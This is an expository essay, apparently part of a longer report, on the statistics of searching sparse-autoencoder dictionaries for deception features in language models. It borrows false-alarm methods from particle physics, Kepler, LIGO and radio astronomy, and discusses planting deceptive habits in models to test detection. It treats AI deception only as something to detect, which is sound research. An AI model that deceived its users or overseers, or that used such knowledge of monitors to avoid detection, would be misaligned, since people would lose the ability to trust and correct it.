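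$$p_{\text{global}} \approx p_{\text{local}} + U_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_0 - c}{2}\right)$$

where *U*₀ is the average number of upcrossings of the low level. In their example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 upcrossings at *c*₀ = 0.5. For a five-sigma peak, *c* is 25, and the formula gives a trials factor of about 37. They compared the method's predictions with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for high peaks.

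The trials factor grows with the range of masses searched and the height of the peak, and is smaller for broad signals. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts typical values in physics and astronomy between about 10 and 1,000. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN discovered the Higgs boson, the correction reduced the significance from 5.9 sigma locally to 5.1 sigma globally, which corresponds to a trials factor of about 100. The trials factor for a search through a dictionary of sparse-autoencoder features can be in the millions.

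Gross and Vitells' method can't give that factor, because it needs a smooth curve and features have no natural order. Renumbering the features would change the number of upcrossings without changing the search. Grosso and colleagues worked out what the method gives for independent points. Extrapolating from a level of 0.5 to a level of 10 (about 3.2 sigma) gives a trials factor of roughly twice the number of tests. For 12 million independent features, the estimate would be 24 million, although Bonferroni's argument shows that the true factor can't exceed 12 million.

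### What counts as elsewhere

Grosso and colleagues say "elsewhere" can cover one distribution, many analyses, or everything a laboratory does. The same three-sigma excess might impress a graduate student who has run one analysis but not the head of an experiment that has run hundreds. Physicists normally correct only for the search they are publishing and rely on the margin in the five-sigma rule to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues accept this as long as the publication states what the correction includes. Lyons adds that the analysts should decide what to include beforehand.

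For dictionaries, the narrowest scope is a single search of a single dictionary. A wider scope includes every prompt set, concept, layer and dictionary that the team tried, and the widest also includes other teams' searches. The roughly 90 safety features in the Claude 3 Sonnet appendix came from many searches of three dictionaries, so such a list needs a correction for at least 12 million features.

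Physicists have run a few searches at the middle scope, checking hundreds of kinds of collision for anything unexpected. The CDF experiment, at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, looked for bumps in 5,036 distributions of mass. According to *General Searches for New Physics* (2008), CDF's five-sigma threshold for one distribution was equivalent to only three sigma after correcting for the number of distributions. One bump passed the threshold, and in *Global Search for New Physics with 2.0/fb at CDF*, Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008) used the formula for independent tests to reduce it from 5.7 sigma to 4.1. They attributed the bump to their simulation's known problems with low-energy jets and did not claim a new particle.

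Another part of the CDF search shows that a discrepancy can survive the trials correction without being a discovery. The physicists compared the shapes of 19,650 distributions with their simulation, and 555 still differed by more than three sigma after the correction for the number of distributions. Chance could not explain these discrepancies, but there was no reason to think they were new physics, and the physicists attributed them to faults in the simulation. In a dictionary search, a feature that tracks fiction or formal register would pass the correction in the same way.

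The CDF physicists also noticed that the four most unusual kinds of collision in a third part of the search all contained an electron and a muon of the same charge, a rare combination. They called this intriguing, but said its significance was difficult to estimate because they had spotted it only after seeing the results. The test they had planned gave a p-value of 8%. Someone who notices that several features in a list of top features concern entrapment or ghosts has much the same difficulty in estimating significance.

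The two large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, CMS and ATLAS, have run similar searches. CMS's *MUSiC* (2020) corrected its p-values for the look-elsewhere effect and found no significant deviations. *Search for new phenomena in leptonic final states at CMS* (2021) reports that this search covered 498 separate classes of collision, plus more than a thousand overlapping ones. ATLAS examined more than 700 classes and 100,000 regions and also found nothing significant. Its method, described in *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018), treats a deviation only as a reason for further tests. Physicists would first re-examine the deviation with a better estimate of the background, then test only that region on new data, so the large trials factor would no longer apply.

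### The excess at 750 GeV

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more photon pairs than expected at a combined mass of around 750 GeV, about 800 times the mass of a proton. A new particle decaying into two photons would produce such an excess, and no established theory predicted such a particle.

*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) reports an ATLAS excess of 3.9 sigma locally, or about 1 chance in 20,000. ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses and widths, so it corrected for this by simulating experiments with no new particle and recording the largest excess in each, whatever its mass and width. The corrected, or global, significance was 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56, which implies a trials factor of around 370. CMS had a weaker excess, which reached 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 sigma globally when CMS combined data from two collision energies.

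An excess at the same mass in two experiments was stronger evidence than an excess in one. But a 1-in-56 chance is not very rare for a laboratory that runs hundreds of searches, and the global figure covered only the photon-pair search. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) warns that a "truly global" significance, allowing for all the other searches, is hard or impossible to estimate properly.

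Within months, both experiments had new data, and the excess did not reappear. ATLAS collected almost four times as much data in 2016 and found no significant excess at that mass, as *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports that CMS found none near 750 GeV. The largest excess in the new CMS data, at about 620 GeV, had a significance of up to 2.7 sigma locally but below one sigma globally.

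Physicists usually interpret the 2015 excess as a fluctuation, not the result of a mistake. A local significance of almost four sigma was not strong evidence in a search of that size, and a dictionary search can be tens of thousands of times larger.

### Perfect matches from a handful of examples

Dictionary searches often use so few examples that we can calculate the chance of a match exactly, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

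Take 10 deceptive passages and 10 honest ones, and suppose a feature gives every deceptive passage a higher score than any honest one. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 passages out of 20. If the feature has nothing to do with which passages are deceptive, its 10 highest scores are equally likely to fall on any of these choices. With *n* examples of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is

$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{2n}{n}$$

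With 10 passages of each kind, a null feature has a 1 in 184,756 chance of separating them perfectly. In a dictionary with 12 million live features, about 65 null features would do so.

If the examples come in pairs, such as two versions of one story with and without a lie, the search may require only that a feature be more active on the deceptive version of each pair. This requirement is much easier to meet by chance, since a null feature meets it for all *n* pairs with probability 1 in 2ⁿ.

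| Examples of each kind | Null features expected to separate the two groups | Null features expected to be right on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48,000 | 375,000 |
| 10 | 65 | 11,700 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 370 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 180 |
| 25 | 0.0000001 | 0.4 |

To bring the corrected p-value below 5%, a search needs at least 16 examples of each kind, or 28 pairs if it compares only within pairs. Reaching five sigma globally takes at least 25 of each kind. These minimums assume a feature that separates the two kinds perfectly, so a real deception feature that misses a few lies would need more examples. We can't place Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 pipeline in this table without knowing how many pairs it used per concept.

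The figures apply to features that give each of the 20 passages a different score. Most features are inactive on most text, though, so many scores will tie at zero. A feature must be active on at least 10 passages to separate them perfectly. A feature active on fewer passages can at best be active only on deceptive ones. This happens by luck about 10% of the time for a feature active on three passages and 0.15% of the time for one active on seven.

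This makes 65 an upper limit. A researcher could get a better estimate by counting the features active on at least half the passages, without looking at which passages are deceptive, and dividing that count by 184,756. If 100,000 features qualify, the expected number of perfect matches by chance is about 0.5. The count will depend on how the search scores a passage, because averaging over hundreds of tokens gives far more features a score above zero than looking at a single token.

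Testing candidates on new data, as ATLAS would, is also practical here. If the 20 passages produce 65 candidates, the next test has to correct for only 65 features, and seven new examples of each kind are enough to get below 5%. The total is then 17 of each kind, compared with 16 for a single large test. The extra example of each kind is worthwhile because the new passages can come from a different source and expose some of the confounds in the old ones.

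### Features that fire on every prompt

Templeton and colleagues' main filter for Claude 3 Sonnet kept features that were active on every prompt in a small set. On average, fewer than 300 of the 12 million live features, or about 1 in 40,000, are active on a given token. If a prompt has 50 tokens and a feature's activity is independent across tokens, an average feature is active on at least one of them with probability 0.00125.

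About 15,000 features then fire on any one prompt. If they fire independently on different prompts, an average of about 19 null features will fire on both of two prompts, and 0.02 on all of three prompts. By this calculation, three prompts would be more than enough, provided the researcher accepts only features that fire on all three. If the researcher instead writes 10 prompts and accepts any feature that fires on at least three, there are 120 possible sets of three, and the expected number of null features rises to almost 3.

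The calculation also assumes that all features fire equally often, which they don't. Suppose 1% of the live features fire on one prompt in 10, and the rest fire so rarely that the average firing rate is still 0.00125.

| Prompts in the set | Null features firing on all, equal rates | Null features firing on all, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 19 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 120 |
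| 4 | 0.00003 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.00000004 | 1.2 |

The average firing rate is the same in both columns, but with unequal rates there are about 5,000 times as many chance matches on three prompts. Almost all of them come from the common features. Negative examples help less than one might hope, since a feature that fires on one prompt in 10 will stay silent on three negative prompts 73% of the time. A better solution is to measure how often each feature fires on ordinary text of the same length. If feature *i* fires on a fraction *rᵢ* of such texts, the expected number of chance matches on *k* prompts is

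$$E_k = \sum_i r_i^{\,k}$$

Anyone with access to the dictionary could calculate this number from a large sample of text, and it would be useful to publish it next to a list of features.

Even the corrected number only covers matches that happen by chance. If every prompt in a set shows an AI lying to its user, features for AI, dialogue and requests will fire on all of them with a probability close to 1. Adding a sixth or tenth prompt of the same kind removes more of the chance matches but none of these confounded features, so they make up a larger share of a shorter list.

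### Related features and the effective number of trials

Features in a dictionary are not independent, because those that split from a single broader feature, like the eleven San Francisco features, will often respond to the same passages. The effective number of trials, which is the number of independent tests that would give the same global p-value, must therefore be smaller than the number of live features.

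ATLAS's general search examined more than 100,000 regions, but many of them overlapped, so they amounted to far fewer independent tests. In simulations with no new physics, about 15% of scans across 686 classes contained at least one p-value below 1 in 10,000. About 1,600 independent tests would produce a p-value that low equally often.

Geneticists have a similar problem when they test millions of DNA variants for links to a disease, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. By convention they require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants. Feature dictionaries have no agreed figure of this kind.

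A researcher can estimate one by shuffling which examples count as deceptive, repeating the whole search and recording the best p-value each time. The share of shuffles that beat a given *p* is the global p-value, and the effective number of trials follows from it:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1 - p_{\text{global}})}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

Shuffling the labels keeps all the correlations between features, and the model doesn't have to process the text again. Grosso and colleagues note that such tests are exact if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

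Duplicate features probably have only a modest effect on the threshold. If every live feature belonged to a group of eleven identical copies, the effective number of trials would fall to about 1.1 million, and the threshold for a 5% error rate would fall from 5.8 to 5.3 sigma. Counting all 12 million as separate trials would be cautious, but not excessively so.

Correlation matters more for interpreting several matches at once. In the example with 10 passages of each kind, the expected number of false matches would still be 65, but they would come in about six groups of eleven. A researcher might see eleven features with related labels, all separating the passages perfectly, and conclude that they confirm one another, when all eleven matches came from the same coincidence.

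The ATLAS simulations show the same clustering. If deviations in different classes were independent, a 15% chance of at least one would imply about a 0.06% chance of three or more. In the simulations the chance was 2%, about 30 times higher, because an error in the predicted background can affect many classes together. ATLAS could account for these shared errors because its simulations included them. Without a similar calculation, a cluster of deception features is not much stronger evidence than the strongest feature in it.

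### When every feature is significant

The danger so far has been too few examples, but very large samples also cause a problem. Deceptive and honest answers will differ at least slightly in length, vocabulary and subject. With enough data, nearly every live feature will therefore show a real difference that passes 5.8 sigma, and its p-value will reflect little more than the sample size.

Lyons gives an example in which physicists expect one event from the known background alone and 10 if a new particle exists. Seeing 10 events is a 5.2-sigma excess over the background and exactly what they would expect with the particle. With ten times as much data, the expected counts become 10 and 100. Seeing 31 events is then a 5.3-sigma excess, but 31 is so far below 100 that the result is about 100 million times more probable without the particle than with it. The two excesses are almost equally significant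 but support opposite conclusions, because only the first is as large as the particle would make it.

A claim about a deception feature therefore needs a prediction of how strongly the feature should respond, as well as a test of whether it responds at all. For two groups of *n* examples whose average scores differ by *d* standard deviations, the significance in sigma is roughly

$$z \approx d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

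OpenAI tested its toxic persona feature on 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary prompts. With samples that large, a difference of only 0.067 standard deviations reaches 5.8 sigma. If the scores followed normal distributions, a feature with this difference would be more active on the jailbreak in about 52% of random pairs of one jailbreak and one ordinary prompt, where chance would give 50%. For the toxic persona feature, the figure is 96% when the jailbreak involves role-playing. Both features would remain significant after correcting for 12 million trials, but only the toxic persona feature would be useful as a monitor.

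## How astronomers measure their false alarms: calibration frames, scrambled data and planted signals

Any estimate of how many features match by chance depends on assumptions about noise, for example that unrelated features fire independently on different prompts. Astronomers make such assumptions too, but they check them by running the same instrument and software on data that can't contain what they are looking for, and counting the false alarms. They also plant artificial signals and count how many the search recovers. Researchers searching a feature dictionary can use both methods, although neither transfers perfectly.

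### Bias, dark and flat frames

The simplest examples come from the camera on an ordinary telescope. Its sensor turns light into electric charge, and its electronics turn the charge in each pixel into a number. A raw image therefore mixes light from the sky with the camera's own contributions, which astronomers isolate by taking separate exposures.

A bias frame is an exposure of zero length with the shutter closed. No light reaches the sensor and no charge has time to build up, so the frame records only the offset that the electronics add to each pixel. A dark frame also has the shutter closed, but it lasts as long as the science exposure and is taken at the same temperature. It records the offset plus the charge that heat releases in the sensor. A few "hot" pixels collect far more of this charge than the rest. A flat frame is an exposure of something evenly bright, such as the twilight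 sky. Every pixel should give the same reading, so differences show which pixels are less sensitive or have dust in front of them.

If *S* is the science image, *D* its dark frame, *F* the flat and *D_F* a dark frame as long as the flat, the corrected image is

$$I = \frac{S - D}{(F - D_F)\,/\,\overline{(F - D_F)}}$$

where the bar means an average over all pixels. Suppose a pixel reads 1,300 in the science image and 300 in the dark frame, and is 80% as sensitive as the average pixel. Its corrected value is 1,000 / 0.8, or 1,250. Astronomers need the bias frame when the dark frame and the science image have different lengths. They subtract the bias first and rescale only the rest, because the thermal charge grows with time and the offset does not.

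A hot pixel can look like a faint star, but it also shows up in a dark frame, which is taken with the shutter closed. In the nearest equivalent test for an SAE, researchers would replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, train an SAE on the resulting activations, label its features as usual and search the labels for deception. A random model has learned nothing about deception, so any match must come from the SAE, the labelling or the words in the text. A flat frame corresponds to measuring how often each feature fires on ordinary text.

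The comparison with a dark frame is imperfect, though, because closing the shutter leaves the camera's own noise unchanged, whereas randomising a model removes everything it has learned, including concepts such as fiction and formal register that cause confounded matches. This control can show how many matches the method produces by itself, but it will undercount those caused by real concepts that accompany deception.

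### Kepler's 7.1-sigma threshold

NASA's Kepler spacecraft measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars, roughly every half hour, for up to four years. When a planet passes in front of its star, an event called a transit, the star dims slightly. This happens once per orbit. For each star, Kepler's software tried a huge number of combinations of orbital period, starting time and transit duration, and scored each by the joint significance of the dips.

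Before the launch, Jenkins and Caldwell (2001) explained how to choose a threshold for this score in *Monte Carlo Methods to Establish Confidence in Planets Discovered by Transit Photometry*. The total number of independent tests across all stars determines how rare a false alarm must be in a single test, and the noise in each star's measurements determines which score is that rare. *Transiting Exoplanet Yields for the Roman Galactic Bulge Time Domain Survey* (2023) gives 17 million tests per star and 100,000 stars, or 1.7 trillion tests. For the whole mission to produce one false alarm on average, the probability per test must be about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is 7.1 sigma if the noise is normally distributed.

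Tenenbaum, Jenkins and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in the First Twelve Quarters*, searched 192,313 targets and found that 115,645 (60%) exceeded the threshold. Some had real planets, but the great majority were false alarms. False alarms can arise when cosmic rays lower a pixel's sensitivity for hours, when image artefacts return as the spacecraft turns, or when stars have spots or pulsate.

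The score also could not distinguish several similar dips from one deep dip and several shallow ones. With noise of 50 parts per million, four dips of 250 parts per million each give a score of 10 sigma, and so do four dips of 20, 30, 50 and 900, although a planet would block about the same amount of light each time. Tenenbaum and colleagues therefore added tests of whether the dips resembled one another. One test left about 36,600 targets. Two more, which Seader, Tenenbaum and colleagues adapted from gravitational-wave searches (*Chi-Square Discriminators for Transiting Planet Detection in Kepler Data*, 2013), left about 11,100. A dictionary search that averages a feature's activation over a set of lies has the same flaw, because one very strong activation can produce a high average even if the feature does not activate on any of the other lies.

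False alarms also lead astronomers to miss real discoveries. *Science Merit Function for the KEPLER Mission* (2020) reports that astronomers often reserved follow-up observations for signals well above 7 sigma, which left many planets with weaker signals unconfirmed.

A later version of the software, described in *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Mission Data* (2015), estimated the noise separately for each star and orbital period and raised the threshold where necessary. *Kepler Data Validation I* (2018) gives a score of 7.7 sigma for Kepler-186f, an Earth-sized planet, and a false-alarm probability of 3 × 10⁻¹³ based on that star's own noise. That probability is about 44 times what a normal distribution would give for the same score. Features also differ from one another, so a single threshold for a whole dictionary would be too lenient for some of them.

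### Upside-down and scrambled starlight

For Kepler's final catalogue, the search software found 32,534 possible transit signals, and an automated vetting program, the Robovetter, accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates. To find out how many of these were noise, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues altered Kepler's data so that it contained no detectable planets, then ran the search and the vetting again (*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog*, 2017).

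They did this in two ways. First, they inverted the brightness measurements, so that every transit became a brightening, which the software ignores. Second, they scrambled the order of the years, putting the fourth first, then the third, second and first. A planet's transits no longer came at regular intervals, but the data within each year stayed in order, so seasonal artefacts remained. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025) explains that the two methods preserve different noise, with inversion keeping the oscillations of the camera's electronics and scrambling keeping the chance alignments of cosmic-ray damage.

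After the team removed stars with known planets or eclipsing companions, the altered data yielded 28,735 false alarms. The Robovetter correctly rejected all but 119 of them. To turn this into a reliability for the real catalogue, let *E* be the share of false alarms that the vetting rejects. If it rejected *N*_rej signals in the real data, there must have been about *N*_rej/*E* false alarms altogether, and the rest of them are among the *N*_acc accepted candidates. The share of candidates that are not false alarms is then

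$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{rej}}}{N_{\text{acc}}}\cdot\frac{1 - E}{E}$$

With 28,500 signals rejected and 4,034 accepted as candidates, about 119 of the candidates should be noise, which makes the catalogue 97% reliable. Reliability is much lower for the candidates that interested astronomers most, the weak signals from planets with long, Earth-like orbits.

| Candidates | Altered data used | False alarms rejected | Reliability |
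|---|---|---|---|
| All | Both | 99.6% | 97% |
| Weak signals, orbits over 200 days | Both | 98.8% | 37% |
| Weak signals, orbits of 200–500 days | Inverted only | 98.5% | 24% |
| Weak signals, orbits of 200–500 days | Scrambled only | 99.1% | 51% |

The vetting was almost as strict for these weak signals as for the rest. But it rejected roughly 50 of them for each one it accepted, so letting through just 1.2% of the false alarms made most of the accepted signals false. Likewise, in a dictionary search for a rare concept, a filter can reject 99.9% of unrelated features and still return mostly unrelated ones.

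Neither set of altered data reproduced the real noise exactly. For some orbital periods, the share of false alarms that failed a particular vetting test differed by as much as 40% between the real and altered data. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) notes that the team also used the altered data to tune the Robovetter's thresholds. The Robovetter may therefore reject the false alarms in those data a little more reliably than new ones.

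To measure how many real planets the search missed, the team added an artificial transit signal to the data for each of 146,294 stars. The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of the artificial signals that the earlier software had detected. Thompson and colleagues also gave every signal a confidence score, so that users could choose their own balance between missed planets and false alarms. Among weak, long-period candidates, keeping only those with scores above 0.6 raised reliability to 85% but lowered the completeness of the vetting to just over 50%. Researchers who publish a list of deception features could offer readers the same choice.

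Researchers can do the equivalent of turning the data upside down in a dictionary search by swapping the labels and looking for features that are more active on honest passages than on deceptive ones. If the swapped search finds as many strong matches as the original, most of the original matches probably have little to do with deception. The comparison is imperfect because some features may really represent honesty. Kepler's inverted data had a similar problem because a few real objects, such as certain binary stars, brighten periodically. The team identified and removed 54 possible cases.

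Researchers can scramble their own data by shuffling the labels that mark passages as deceptive or honest. They may need to shuffle the labels by whole document, much as the Kepler team moved whole years of data. Suppose 50 deceptive passages come from 10 documents and 50 honest ones from 10 others. Passages from the same document share a subject and a style, so a feature that responds to either will tend to respond similarly to all of them. If researchers shuffle the labels of the 100 passages individually, the probability that a feature separates the two groups perfectly by luck appears to be about 1 in 10²⁹. If they shuffle the labels of the 20 documents instead, the probability is 1 in 184,756, high enough for a large dictionary to contain dozens of such features.

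### Sliding one detector against another

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. The two LIGO detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, first recorded one in September 2015, from the merger of two black holes. In *GW150914*, Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) had to show that noise was very unlikely to have produced the same signal in both detectors. They couldn't calculate that probability from theory, because the noise varies over time and includes sudden glitches. They also couldn't record noise alone, because nothing blocks gravitational waves the way a camera's shutter blocks light.

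A real gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the two detectors, so the search accepted only pairs of signals less than 15 milliseconds apart. To measure how often such pairs occur by accident, the researchers shifted one detector's record by a tenth of a second or more and repeated the search. The shift moved the two detections of any real wave too far apart to count as a pair, so the researchers could treat the pairs they still found as accidents. Sixteen days of data allow about 14 million such shifts, which gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of accidental pairs.

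None of those pairs was as strong as the real signal. Because the researchers had divided the search into three classes, they multiplied the false-alarm rate by three, to less than one in 203,000 years. The probability of a false alarm that strong within the 16 days was below 2 × 10⁻⁷, a significance of more than 5.1 sigma. The second-strongest candidate had a false-alarm rate of one in 2.3 years and a false-alarm probability of 2%, and they did not claim it as a detection. The researchers had tuned the search on earlier data, and they froze its settings when the first signal appeared.

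*Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes a separate search that assumed much less about the shape of the wave. It used 1.6 million time shifts, equivalent to 67,400 years of background data. One class of this background had a long tail of strong, brief glitches, which anyone assuming well-behaved noise would have missed.

Shuffling concept labels applies this method to a sparse-autoencoder dictionary. It works without a text free of deception, just as LIGO's version worked without a sky free of gravitational waves. Stronger claims need more shuffles, and a five-sigma claim needs millions.

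However, more shuffles can't make up for having too few texts. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that the precision of LIGO's method stops improving after some number of shifts, because every shift reuses the same data.

The method also assumes that noise in one detector is independent of noise in the other. A disturbance that reached both at once would produce a pair in the real data but not in the shifted data, so it would look like a discovery. Each site has sensors to catch such disturbances. In a dictionary search, a confound can cause the same kind of false discovery. If all the lies come from novels, for instance, a feature for fiction separates the real groups but not the shuffled ones, which mix the sources.

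### Planted signals

LIGO's researchers also tested themselves. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an early challenge in which the organisers added two simulated signals to the data without telling the search teams how many there were or when they occurred.

The best-known test came in 2010, when the organisers moved the mirrors in the LIGO detectors and the Virgo detector in Italy to imitate a passing wave, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011). The signal seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so researchers called it the Big Dog. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) says a small team was sworn to silence until the "opening of the envelope". Most researchers quickly accepted that the signal was either real or planted, and analysed it and wrote up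 the results without knowing which. Researchers also found that slightly outdated software explained some puzzling results.

To do the same with a dictionary, researchers would train a deceptive habit into a model, then ask another team to find it using only the features. The second team should also receive some untouched models, so that it can't assume there is always something to find. OpenAI's emergent-misalignment experiments were a step in this direction, but the researchers knew what the misbehaviour was, so their work was closer to Kepler's artificial transits than to the Big Dog.

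Each planted habit requires training a model, so a team can run far fewer tests than astronomers could with Kepler, where they could test more than 100,000 stars. Even if the team found all 10 of 10 planted habits, the true success rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). The result also may not apply to other dictionaries. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that completeness varied significantly between versions of Kepler's software, so each catalogue needed its own measurement. A new layer or a larger dictionary would probably need a new measurement too.

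Knowing what to plant is a harder problem. Geometry determines the shape of a transit, and general relativity predicts the gravitational wave from two merging black holes, but no theory predicts what a model's activations look like when it deceives. A habit learned from a few thousand similar examples may leave a stronger and simpler trace than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. A low success rate on planted habits would count against dictionary searches, but a high one would be only weak evidence that they can find deception nobody planted.

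### A signal from Proxima Centauri

In April and May 2019, the Breakthrough Listen project pointed the Parkes radio telescope in Australia at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for 26 hours. The researchers were looking for very narrow radio signals, which only technology is known to produce. Human technology produces enormous numbers of them, so the telescope alternated between the star and other parts of the sky. A signal from a transmitter near the star should disappear when the telescope points away, whereas one from a mobile phone mast usually won't.

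Smith, Price and colleagues (2021), in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, counted 4,172,702 narrow signals. Of these, 5,160 appeared in more than one observation of the star and in none of the observations pointed away from it. Only one, which became known as BLC1, survived closer inspection. It was near 982 megahertz, lasted for hours and drifted slowly in frequency, as a signal from a moving planet would. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026) says it was the first signal to pass all the project's filters at the time.

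Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, ruled out aircraft, satellites and space probes because none would have matched the signal's drift for long enough. No transmitter was registered at that frequency, and later observations of the star did not find the signal again, but none of these checks identified its source.

Sheikh and colleagues explained BLC1 by examining signals that the filter had already discarded. They searched other frequencies for anything that appeared at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to it. They found 111 matches, of which 36 looked very similar to BLC1. Another 27 signals looked like its mirror image, drifting the other way. All of these look-alikes also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star, so they were certainly interference. Some were separated from BLC1 by multiples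 of about 2 megahertz, a common frequency for the clocks in electronic devices. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that BLC1 was produced by several electronic signals mixing together.

BLC1 had passed the filter because its strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's schedule. The filter had selected it from a family of perhaps hundreds of signals, so the coincidence is less remarkable than it would be for one signal chosen beforehand. Smith and colleagues think any signal that passes the filter will probably be an odd case of human interference, since real transmitters must be rare.

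Matched texts serve the same purpose in a dictionary search. Researchers write two versions of each passage, as similar as possible except that one contains a lie, and keep the features that fire only on that one. They could strengthen this filter in several ways, based on the BLC1 case.

The honest and deceptive versions of a passage should be equally long. Parkes observed the star for 30 minutes at a time but each comparison for only 5, so faint interference was more likely to be missed in the comparison. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will be active somewhere in 95% of 300-token passages, but in only 39% of 50-token ones. If the lies are longer than the honest versions, such a feature will often seem to be associated with lying.

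Researchers should also look for weak activity in the honest versions. Sheikh and colleagues re-examined the comparison observations for signals below the original detection threshold. SAEs also set weak responses to zero, so a feature that appears inactive may have been just below the cut-off. The encoder's values before the cut-off would show whether it was.

The most useful step may be to search for similar features. For each feature that passes the filter, researchers can list others that rise and fall on the same passages, including those the filter rejected. If a candidate deception feature closely follows a dozen features that also fire on honest hesitation or formal apologies, it may also be responding to these. It may have passed only because the honest versions happened to contain too few apologies.

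### No empty sky

Breakthrough Listen could reject a signal that also appeared when the telescope pointed away from Proxima Centauri, because a transmitter there can't also be in another part of the sky. A deception feature that fires on an honest text is harder to interpret. A contract, a job interview or an apology may contain no lie, but each involves the possibility of one, and a capable model may well represent that possibility. Researchers who reject every feature that fires on such texts may discard real deception features, but if they excuse the firing because the texts are "really" about trust, the control can't rule anything out.

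Comparing a lie with a text much further from deception, such as an encyclopedia entry on granite, leaves almost every confound in place, because the entry also lacks people, motives and conversation. Radio astronomers have a milder version of this problem. If a comparison point is too close to the star, the telescope might still pick up the star's signal, and if it is too far away, the interference may be different. The comparison points for BLC1 were about 13 and 46 degrees from the star, much further than usual, and Sheikh and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the observations. Astronomers can at least measure that distance in degrees, whereas there is no agreed measure of how far a text is from deception.

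The right control also depends on the claim. To show that a feature fires on text about deception, researchers need texts that don't discuss deception, and people will disagree about which texts those are. If the claim is that a feature fires when the model itself deceives, a good control is the model's honest explanation of how a con trick works, because the model is discussing deception without lying.

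Physicists can often avoid these choices by simulating data without a signal, although Grosso and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation if each simulation requires retraining a model. Researchers testing dictionaries can't simulate a language model that lacks a concept of deception but is otherwise normal. The available controls are a random model, shuffled labels and imperfectly matched texts, and they will give different false-alarm rates. Thompson and colleagues had the same difficulty with their two kinds of altered data, which gave 24% and 51%, and they published both figures.

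## What the same search finds where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They analysed the scan with methods that were common at the time and found parts of the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some volumes passed by chance.

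*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this story as a warning to people who study neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for and still get an explanation. Other researchers have run similar tests on sparse autoencoders, using language models with random weights, artificial data with known features, and dictionaries with random parts. None of these tests looked for deception in particular, but they measure how much of the usual evidence for a feature turns up when the feature can't be real.

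### Film reviews in a random network

The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights set randomly. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer they found the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested each for a correlation with sentiment. Some components correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, even though the network was untrained. The researchers left out the correction for multiple tests in order to copy the salmon study.

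They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a review's sentiment from the random network's activations, and it did better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss because "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations whatever the weights are. A probe can learn that difference, which will also be present in new reviews.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the correlations the easy case, because an ordinary correction for multiple tests would remove them. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a randomised network. To look for such cases, the researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 copies that had fresh random weights. If *B* is the number of copies and *m* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

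$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the copies. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the last layers also predicted the latitude and longitude of named places clearly better than random versions did.

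One hundred random copies of a model can't give a p-value below 1 in 101. A five-sigma result would take about 3.5 million copies, and a dictionary search would need a new SAE for each copy. Random models are therefore better for exposing large mistakes than for supporting a very strong claim.

The paper sorts the ways an explanation can fail into four kinds, each of which could affect a dictionary search.

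| Failure | What goes wrong | Possible case in a dictionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or the random seed, or lacks a correction for many tests | A feature separates 10 lies from 10 honest passages by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | The model represents deception in a way that no single direction captures |
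| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well from different features |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and report another | A feature that fires on text about lies becomes evidence that the model is lying |

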